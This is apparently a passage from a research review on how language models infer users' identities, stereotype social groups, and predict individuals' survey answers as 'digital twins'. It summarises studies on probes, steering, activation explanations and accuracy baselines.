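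The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B after the introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. They trained probes on the introductions alone, so the probes couldn't learn the stereotypes from their training examples. They also asked each model direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user at a festival from their culture.

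When the topics were neutral, the models mostly retained what the user had stated. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% to the end on Llama but fell to 67% for age on OLMo. OLMo's answers also became less accurate, mostly because it declined to answer or didn't mention any group. This comparison helps distinguish forgetting an identity from replacing it with a stereotype.

When the user gave no details, stereotypical topics strongly affected the probes' output. The probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations after topics associated with Asian people, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly, but one of Llama's festival stories featured Korean street food and K-pop.

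These guesses may be right. If Asian users were twice as likely as other users to raise each of the six topics, and each topic were independent evidence, raising all six would multiply the odds that a user is Asian by 64. Nobody can check the guesses, because the templates weren't written by real users. But once a user has said what their race is, liking miso soup should hardly change the model's guess about their race.

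Gemma often failed this test. For users who said they were White or non-binary, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56–74% of conversations and the stated group in 24–39%. Llama was robust to most of the stereotypes, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. The effect on answers was smaller. When replying to indirect requests, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often after stereotyped topics than after neutral ones, across all combinations of genders.

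The probes were trained on one-line introductions and may misread longer conversations. Even with neutral topics and no stated age, the probes on Llama and Gemma increasingly identified the user as a child. Holmov and colleagues found that similar probes, trained on explicit clues, scored 0.98–0.99 on clues of that kind but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. The change in Gemma's replies is therefore more convincing than the larger change in its probe readings.

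Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by steering them toward the user's stated identity. By the end of the conversation, the model's top inference matched the stated group in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. Too much steering ruined the answers, which eventually consisted only of the group's name.

Correction mostly failed when users had stated nothing about themselves. The researchers steered the models toward the "no information" setting, which the probes had learned from introductions without details, but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect requests. Replacing one assumption with another was evidently easier than getting a model to make none, yet most users never tell a chatbot their race or class. It is also unclear how such assumptions affect people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026)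 followed users of personalised models but tested only attributes users had stated, and lists the effects of inferred attributes as an important gap.

### An English message and a Russian reply

Sometimes a model seems to be stereotyping a user when something else is wrong. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigated one of the Russian replies, from a conversation about suicide and self-harm. The user had mentioned vodka, so it might seem that the model replied in Russian because it associated vodka with Russians.

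The researchers checked this with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and describes them in words. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training reduces the error

average of ‖activations − reconstruction‖²

The verbaliser first learns to summarise text. It then trains without being given correct descriptions, unlike Transluce's decoders, which learn from examples with known answers. Its descriptions improve because a vague or irrelevant one gives the reconstructor too little information to reproduce the activations well. The trained autoencoders reproduced 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

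For the Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian, not English. References to Russian appeared before the model reached the word "vodka". Claude processes text from left to right, so the activations at those tokens couldn't depend on that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the reply didn't depend on the word either.

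Four other conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, showed the same pattern. In each, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the model began writing in it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages. Because the guesses were so persistent and often came before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They predicted that some examples would pair a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply.

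They later found training data that matched this description. A model that learns from such data can predict the reply better by looking for traces of the original language in the English prompt. If the phrasing suggests a translation from Russian, the reply in the training data will probably be in Russian. The inference may have been accurate for the faulty examples, but it was misleading for a real person who had written in English. The data also taught the model to act on the inference, but even a native Russian speaker who writes in English will usually want an English reply.

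The champagne test rules out only one word as the cause, so the model could still have associated something else in the message with Russians. But the faulty data can explain all five languages, while a stereotype explanation would need a separate clue in each conversation. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the foreign-language replies disappeared.

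The descriptions would have been weak evidence without these checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false details, though the general theme is usually right. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recur over several tokens, as the references to Russian did, are more likely to be true. The verbaliser also has the same problem as Transluce's decoders, because it can make inferences of its own. The autoencoders could identify users' traits, such as gender and occupation, but the researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on such tests too.

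The actual replies are a better check on the five conversations, because an ordinary reader of an English message would have little reason to expect an answer in Korean. The correct diagnosis also affects the remedy. Steering the model away from its assumption about Russians might have stopped this reply, but it would have left the faulty examples in the training data and the same problem in other languages.

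## Predicting how members of a social group think

A model that has inferred a user's nationality or age may then predict that the user thinks like other people of that nationality or age. Researchers study this second step by telling the model which group to consider. Some find that models greatly exaggerate the differences between groups, and others find that models understate them. Both findings can be true, because the results depend on the task and on how researchers measure the differences.

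### Silicon samples

Researchers usually give the model a persona prompt, such as "You are a Republican", followed by a survey question. They send the prompt many times and treat the answers as a sample of the group.

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the early case that a language model can predict how members of a social group think. They turned the details of real participants in American election surveys into short backstories, had GPT-3 answer as each person, and called the result a "silicon sample". They argued that GPT-3 contains many biases, each matching a different part of the population, rather than the single uniform bias other researchers had often assumed, and that the right backstory selects the right one. They called the closeness of the match "algorithmic fidelity", and claimed it for groups, not individuals. GPT-3's simulated votes fitted the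 reported ones well for most groups but poorly for political independents.

Group labels carry real information about what members think. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation with real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But *SimBench* (2025) found that models predict the answers of specific demographic groups less well than those of the general population, at least on questions chosen because groups differ most on them.

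### Insiders, outsiders and models

A simulated answer can sound like one from a member of a group and still be what outsiders imagine a member would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 people and 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others as they thought a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions "from the perspective of" each group.

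One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Six measures of similarity across the four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern held in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, but in more than half for the other two groups. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 brought up being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The pattern did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic.

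Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's group. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it, so a label like "a Black man" leads the model to draw on writing about Black men as well as writing by them. A name is more closely tied to authorship. When the researchers replaced the label with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers for Black personas usually moved closer to those of Black participants, but the problem remained. Names helped less with White personas.

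The models also made each group too uniform, which researchers call flattening. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three across 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models kept describing how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

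Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model minimises its error in pretraining by matching the distribution of what people write, as in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. Later training toward one good answer may matter more, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is a cause in the two GPT models.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and even then it matched human variety only on a measure that counts unusual words. A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas doesn't need demographic labels. Random personas with details such as a cat named George usually produced the most variety, and star signs also did well on one model.

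Newer models still make people seem more alike than they are. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found this problem among simulated people in all eight models it tested. Both methods it examined for fine-tuning models to play personas made the problem worse.

### What a Democrat sees in an inkblot

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art. No group has an established view of these, whereas groups have well-known positions on the subjects of political surveys.

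In the first-order task, 300 people named three objects, three concepts and one feeling that each image brought to mind. In the second-order task, other people predicted what members of two contrasting groups would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, using a persona for the first. The researchers then showed each list of words to a language model and asked which of the two groups it came from. Guessing would be right half the time, and a higher score means the groups' answers were easier to tell apart. The table shows the scores with GPT-4o mini as the classifier.

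| Groups | People, for themselves | People, predicting others | GPT-4o mini, in persona | GPT-4o mini, predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 90.4% |
| Men and women | 53.8% | 74.8% | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 99.9% |
| City and country people | 50.8% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 95.4% |
| Morning and night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

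People's own associations were only weakly related to their group. People exaggerated the differences between groups when they predicted others' answers, and GPT-4o mini exaggerated them much more. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", because the model's predictions resembled neither people's own answers nor the model's answers in persona.

The classifier may share the stereotypes it is meant to detect, which would inflate the scores. When Llama was the classifier, the score for GPT-4o mini's predictions about men and women fell to 71.0%, not far above the 63.8% for people's predictions. The gap remained large for Republicans and Democrats, at 83.8% against 57.4%. The instructions given to both people and models also falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups. This false claim can't easily explain why the models exaggerated more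 than people did, unless models take such hints more literally.

The paper's experiment doesn't support the abstract's further claim that models kept hallucinating stereotypes after fine-tuning on participants' answers. The researchers put a participant's answers to three images into GPT-4o mini's prompt, without fine-tuning the model, and had it predict the answer to a fourth. The predictions were more alike than people's answers, but they hardly differed between groups.

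### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports the opposite error. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

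The models' estimates varied between societies only 43–49% as much as the survey averages did. Within a society, their ratings varied more across situations than people's did, so a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale doesn't explain the small differences between societies. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was 0.23 to 0.33.

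The four models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. None of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The survey respondents were mostly students and did not represent whole populations, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

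Compression isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows little about 90 societies should give them similar estimates, because a guess near the overall average is the safest one. A fairer check is how large a real difference to expect for each point of difference that the model predicts:

real difference per predicted point = correlation × (spread of survey averages ÷ spread of model estimates)

For GPT-5, this is 0.27 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.55. This is a rough estimate because both figures are averages over 150 scenarios. If GPT-5 predicts that two societies differ by one point, the real difference is probably about half a point. GPT-5 therefore overstates the particular differences it predicts, even though it understates how much societies differ overall.

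### How exaggeration and compression fit together

Part of the conflict comes from the measure. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that models exaggerate differences between countries as well as between political camps, which seems to contradict Eriksson and colleagues. But it measures how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

share explained = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

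This share rises when groups move apart, but also when the members of each group become more alike. Figures in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2025) show the effect. Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak had GPT-4 fill in a short personality questionnaire 1,000 times as an American, in English, and 1,000 times as a South Korean, in Korean. These are the results for agreeableness, with the shares calculated for equal numbers from each country.

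| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| American average minus South Korean average | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation among Americans | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation among South Koreans | 2.07 | 0.94 |
| Share of variation explained by country | about 5% | about 16% |

GPT-4 made the two countries' averages about a quarter closer than they really are. Yet country explained three times as much of the variation among the simulated people as among real people, because the simulated people within each country were so similar. Whether GPT-4 appears to understate or exaggerate the difference between the countries therefore depends on whether one looks at the averages or at the share of variation that country explains.

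The same problem affects another result in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, that models inflate the gaps between groups two to four times. The paper measures these gaps by the share of each group that answers at the high end of a scale. If all the simulated members of a group answer alike, that share is either 0% or 100%, so a small difference in averages can look like a large gap. The country results are also weaker because the researchers simulated only about 90 people per question, spread over as many as 63 countries. With so few people per country, country can seem to explain much of the variation even if the answers are random. This is less of a problem for the results on political camps, since there are far fewer camps.

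The task given to the model also matters. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) asked the same models the same questions in two ways. In one, the model answered as a single person aged either 18–34 or 65 and over. In the other, it estimated the distribution of scores for the whole age group. Scores ranged from 3 to 9, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. Younger people were lonelier in all four countries studied. In Italy, the older group averaged 0.89 points lower than the younger group.

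| Model | Older minus younger in Italy, answering as one person | Older minus younger in Italy, estimating the group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | +1.23 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.65 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.86 | −0.31 |

When answering as one person, Mistral clearly reversed the real difference between the age groups in three countries, and GPT-5.6 Terra reversed it in two. When estimating, all three models gave a smaller gap between the age groups than the survey did in every country. DeepSeek's role-play put both age groups about 0.8 points too low on average, but it looks accurate in the table because these errors cancelled out in the difference between the groups.

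This fits the compressed estimates of everyday norms, but it can't explain the inkblot results, where GPT-4o mini exaggerated more when predicting others than when playing a persona. The inkblot task asked for words that each group would say, and a model can answer that with whatever seems most typical. Estimating an average, as in the study of norms, leaves less room for caricature. The inkblot task also contrasted two groups and stated that they differed, while the study of norms asked about one society at a time.

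The size of the real difference between groups also matters. People's associations with the inkblots hardly differed by group, so almost any difference a model predicted was an exaggeration. Norms differ between societies, so a model could easily understate those differences. Because the two studies vary in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes.

### Do models repeat people's mistakes?

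Psychologists disagree about how accurate human stereotypes are. In 1954 Gordon Allport defined a stereotype as an exaggerated belief about a category of people. Lee Jussim has since argued that many beliefs about demographic groups match measured differences fairly well, though beliefs about national character often do not. He distinguishes two kinds of accuracy: how close a belief is to the real figure, and how well a set of beliefs tracks which groups score higher. The language models that Eriksson and colleagues tested did poorly on both.

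Critics such as Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian reply that many stereotypes aren't estimates of averages. People agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus even though very few mosquitoes do, and a similar belief about a social group can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a percentage can. A belief that is right about averages also doesn't explain why the groups differ.

One hypothesis is that models exaggerate real differences between groups. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies this "kernel of truth" idea to models' beliefs about political parties. It could also describe some of GPT-4's personality scores, since GPT-4 got the direction right for all five traits. Niszczota and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes, because national stereotypes are often wrong and would not have helped. But a stereotype about one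 pair of countries can still be accurate.

Two of the models reversed the real age difference in loneliness. This result doesn't fit the idea, but it matches the familiar stereotype that old people are lonelier, which is mistaken for these countries. Li and colleagues point out that their design can't show whether the stereotype caused the error. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models pick up other people's misconceptions, because they collected those misconceptions in outsiders' imitations and found that models' answers resembled them.

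In other cases, models seem to make errors that people don't. GPT-4o mini's predicted associations for the inkblots differed from people's predictions in both content and strength. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes of 50 identity groups and found systematic mismatches. But models can reproduce the general pattern of human stereotypes. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, had six models rate people from China's 34 regions. Most models rated people from richer regions as more competent but somewhat less warm, a trade-off that psychologists also find in people's stereotypes.

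Sometimes a model should reproduce a mistaken stereotype. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives the example of simulating what English people think of the French. If the English are wrong about the French, an accurate simulation will reproduce their mistake. It should still avoid stereotyping the English themselves.

### Why looking realistic isn't enough

A researcher who has no data from a group might ask people whether a simulated answer seems realistic. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, found that this check can fail to catch stereotypes. They had GPT-5.4 create 20 personas for each group and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They searched for situations in which groups chose differently and kept 506. In one, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off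 an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. In another, every non-binary persona made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

The researchers then showed 500 Americans pairs of these cases and asked which deserved more urgent review for bias. The participants knew that AI characters had made the choices, but many judged a case by whether it matched their idea of the real group. One objected that the siren case made women look fearful, while another wrote that it "definitely fits". Someone else found the name tags believable. When male personas called caregivers more often than female personas did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are "more attentive to children's needs".

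That last participant treated a departure from the stereotype as an error. Of the 451 written explanations the researchers analysed, 13 defended a difference with a stereotype and 9 rejected a difference because it contradicted one. These counts show that a simulation could get better ratings by becoming more stereotyped. They don't measure how often people would mistake a stereotype for realism, because the question was about priority for review.

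Agreement between models is no better a test. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max reproduced the order of the groups' choices in more than 92% of the 306 cases the researchers reran. But both models used personas written by GPT-5.4, so they were given any stereotypes those personas contained. All three models may also have learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

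## Predicting the answers of particular people

A model can be right about a group's average and wrong about most of its members, so researchers have begun to give models detailed data about individuals. A digital twin is a language model given one real person's data, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers, to predict how that person would answer other questions. Published accuracy scores for twins are high, but much of that accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer. Twins also capture something about the individual, seemingly more when the data relate closely to the question.

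### The headline scores

The best-known twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each person's transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer questions from the General Social Survey as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers used this consistency as the standard:

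relative accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

The first version of the study, from 2024, reported a relative accuracy of 85%.

Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released a public dataset for building twins. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, with 500 questions in total, which took each person 2.42 hours on average. Their twins had a relative accuracy of 88%, based on a score that gives credit for near misses:

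accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer ÷ length of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is one point off scores 83%. The twins averaged 72%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Twins built on GPT-4.1, with each person's full survey record in the prompt, scored 74.8% on the same accuracy measure. But the same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts. Random answers scored 62.9%.

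For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with people's answers across participants. The average correlation was 0.197, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Demographics alone gave 0.145. Park's team reported a much higher correlation in 2024, but calculated it across questions for each participant.

Psychologists make the same distinction when they study how well people judge personality. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* defines trait accuracy as the ability to tell which people are more agreeable than others, and profile accuracy as the ability to tell whether one person is more agreeable than extraverted. Without knowing the person, it is easier to reach a high level of profile accuracy than of trait accuracy. For example, most people would prefer a free lunch to a parking fine, so a twin that predicts this will be right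 about nearly everyone.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of a twin's accuracy concerns the individual. They start from the item mean, which is the average answer that people give to one question, and treat everything else in a person's answer as a deviation from it. Part of the deviation is stable, meaning that it would recur if the person answered again, and the rest is noise. The stable part consists of a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people do and a part specific to the question:

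answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific part + noise

Suppose that Maya, Tom and Lucy rate how much they enjoy cooking and flying, from 0 to 10. All the numbers here are invented.

| Person and question | Answer | Item mean | General tendency | Question-specific part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, cooking | 10 | 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tom, cooking | 5 | 7 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
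| Lucy, cooking | 6 | 7 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Maya, flying | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tom, flying | 7 | 4 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Lucy, flying | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Maya is generally enthusiastic, unlike Lucy. Tom is average overall, but he likes flying much more than the others do and cooking much less. A researcher who saw only these six answers couldn't tell which parts were noise. If Maya rated cooking 8 a month later, the change would show that some of her first answer was temporary.

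Suppose a program predicts that everyone will rate cooking 7 and flying 4. It is off by 3, 2 and 1 points on cooking and by 1, 3 and 2 on flying, an average of 2 points on a ten-point scale. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, although it uses no information about Maya, Tom or Lucy. It also correctly predicts that Maya and Lucy prefer cooking to flying, so it would do fairly well on profile accuracy. But because it makes the same predictions for all three, it can't identify which of them likes cooking most.

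A twin that predicted 8, 3 and 4 for cooking would also be off by 2 points each time, and so would also score 80%. Yet it would rank the three people perfectly. The accuracy score can't distinguish this twin from a program that treats everyone alike, which is why Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the answers and the predictions before comparing them:

share of deviations explained = (correlation between people's deviations and predicted deviations)²

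They applied this to predictions from four datasets: *Twin-2K-500*, the 19 later studies, the "silicon sample" research's GPT-3 answers to an American election survey, and a set of social science experiments with predictions from a Qwen model fine-tuned on similar experiments. The item-mean baseline in the table predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Share of deviations the model explains |
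|---|---|---|---|
| 19 later studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline was more accurate than the model in every dataset. In *Twin-2K-500*, the baseline's relative accuracy was about 93%, compared with 89% for the twins in the same analysis. So a method can score close to people's own consistency without any information about the individual.

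This comparison is unfair to the twin when a researcher wants to simulate a new survey, because the baseline needs other people's answers to the question, which the researcher doesn't have. The twin has to estimate the item mean as well as the person's deviation from it. The result still undermines accuracy as evidence that a model represents a particular person, much as word counts undermined the high probe scores for users' age and gender. Ahn and colleagues found that only 6 of 52 empirical papers proposing or using simulated respondents had compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of the six had reported an item-mean baseline.

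### How much there is to predict

A share of 5% could mean that the twins miss a lot or that people's deviations are mostly random. Repeated answers can help distinguish the two. *Twin-2K-500* asked participants some of its questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 of these repeated questions. They estimated that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. This is the test–retest ceiling, the most that any predictor could explain if the remaining variance is unpredictable. The twins explained 5.3% of the variance, or about 9% of that ceiling.

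Of the 61.2 percentage points, 6.4 came from people's general tendencies and 54.8 were specific to the question. In the invented example, Tom's liking for flying would therefore matter far more than Maya's general enthusiasm. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but about a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so most of what the twins missed was not noise.

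An earlier answer falls short of 100% partly because it is noisy too. The ceiling may be slightly too high, since some participants could have remembered what they said four weeks before, making their opinions look more stable than they are. But that could hardly explain a gap this large.

The twins did much better on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about participants' support for particular policies, the question-specific part they recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that policy task, it was 0.4%, even though the amount of stable question-specific variation was similar. The survey record includes party and political ideology, which bear directly on policy, but presumably contains less that is relevant to the other questions.

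But missing information is only part of the explanation. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records the twins had received. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in *Twin-2K-500* and 9.0% in the later studies, two to three times as much as the twins. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers how each item in the record relates to the target question. Even so, the records evidently contained useful information that the language models did not turn into predictions.

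### Giving the predictions to the wrong people

Explaining 4.4% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. To test whether this correlation depended on matching each twin to the right person, Ahn and colleagues kept all the twins' predictions from the 19 studies but randomly reassigned them to other participants in the same study. In the invented example, Maya might get the predictions for Tom, Tom those for Lucy, and Lucy those for Maya. Reassignment doesn't change the average or spread of the predictions for each question, so it preserves any accuracy that comes from knowing how people in general answer.

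The share explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036% in each of 10,000 reassignments. The twins therefore contained a small amount of real information about the people they were meant to imitate.

The test doesn't show that the signal goes beyond group membership. If the twin of a Republican gives typical Republican answers, those answers will fit a Republican better than they fit a randomly chosen participant. In the comparison between prompts, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographics alone, and 4.4% with the full record. So about half of the signal was available from demographics, and the rest required the more personal answers. Reassigning predictions only among people with the same demographics would test more directly whether the signal goes beyond group membership.

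Peng and colleagues argue that their twins rely heavily on demographics, partly because the twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of real people (0.252). This comparison probably overstates the reliance, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could match, whereas both sets of twins come from the same model. The small gain in correlation from the full record is better evidence that the twins rely on demographics.

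### Cronbach's four kinds of accuracy

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1950s, when they studied how well people predict one another's answers to personality questionnaires. The total score of a judge (the person predicting) was supposed to measure empathy or social sensitivity. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), a technical report that preceded an influential 1955 article, showed that this score mixes four things.

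| Component | What the judge has to get right | Closest part of Ahn and colleagues' split |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high answers are overall | The average of all the item means |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers than others | Differences between item means |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers in general | General tendency |
| Differential accuracy | How a person's answer to one question departs from what the other three would predict | Question-specific part |

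Cronbach used "stereotype" to mean a judge's idea of the typical person, which need not involve a social group. A judge who predicts the item means gets the first two rows exactly right but captures nothing in the others. Cronbach's scheme did not separate stable deviations from noise, but Ahn and colleagues' repeated answers make this possible.

Cronbach also worked out how strongly a judge should distinguish between people. A judge who minimises squared error should use this rule for each question:

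spread of predictions = correlation with the real answers × spread of the real answers

The weaker the evidence, the more alike the predictions should be, as with the estimates for 90 societies. For instance, a teacher who knows that IQ scores have a standard deviation of 16 should make estimates that vary less than that, unless the estimates correlate perfectly with the real scores. Cronbach cites a finding that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. The guesses about new mothers' thoughts followed a similar pattern.

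This rule explains how twins can contain a real signal and still lose to the item mean. If a twin gets the item mean right, its squared error relative to the baseline's is

1 + s² − 2rs

where r is its correlation with people's answers to the question and s is the spread of its predictions divided by the spread of people's answers. In the 19 studies, r averaged about 0.2 and s was typically 0.63. These figures give 1 + 0.40 − 0.25, so the error would be about 14% larger than that of predicting the item mean for everyone. If s were reduced to 0.2, as Cronbach's rule recommends, the error would be 4% smaller than the baseline's.

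Researchers usually criticise simulated people for being too alike, and a population of these twins would be too uniform. But the twins' answers vary too much as predictions about individuals, because so little of the variation matches real differences between people. Making the answers more or less varied would therefore reduce one problem and worsen the other.

Later psychologists reduced the scheme to two kinds of accuracy. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* defines normative accuracy as correctly perceiving how someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as correctly perceiving how they differ from the average. The average personality profile is flattering, so a judge can gain normative accuracy just by thinking well of people. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, isolates distinctive accuracy by subtracting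 the sample's average on each question from each person's self-description. Ahn and colleagues begin their calculation with the same step.

### Longer interviews and more relevant data

The strongest defence of twins is a revised version of the interview study. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than those available in 2024, to compare several kinds of information about the same 1,052 people. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview and never gave the model a person's answer to the question it was predicting.

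| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Here the better twins clearly beat a prediction that ignores the individual. The most common answer already has a relative accuracy of about 75%, which makes the original figure of 85% less impressive than it sounded. But the twin with both sources closes two-thirds of the distance between the most common answer and people's own consistency:

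(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

Demographic twins closed only about a twentieth of the gap. Twins with both sources also agreed with the person more often (73%) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64%), while demographic twins agreed less often with the person (61%) than with that simulation (75%).

Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and another holds shares in it. They collected the data before the company existed, and they let academic researchers apply for access to the survey answers and the twins' predictions.

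How relevant the source material was to the questions may explain much of the difference between these results and the weak correlations in the 19 studies. The interview covered family, work and current issues, which the General Social Survey also asks about. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The survey-based twins were also given the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about new situations that the original survey was not designed to cover.

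Length seems to matter less. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that models predicted people's personality answers nearly as well from selected information closely related to personality as from their full records. Using a newer model didn't make up for a lack of relevant information. On the *Twin-2K-500* decision tasks, newer models had accuracies of 67.8–72.0%, but most of their correlations within a question were still below 0.30.

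Even detailed interviews did not improve predictions about economic games, in which participants decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Demographic twins were off by 0.27, and predicting the sample's average for everyone would have been off by 0.28. The twins' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money.

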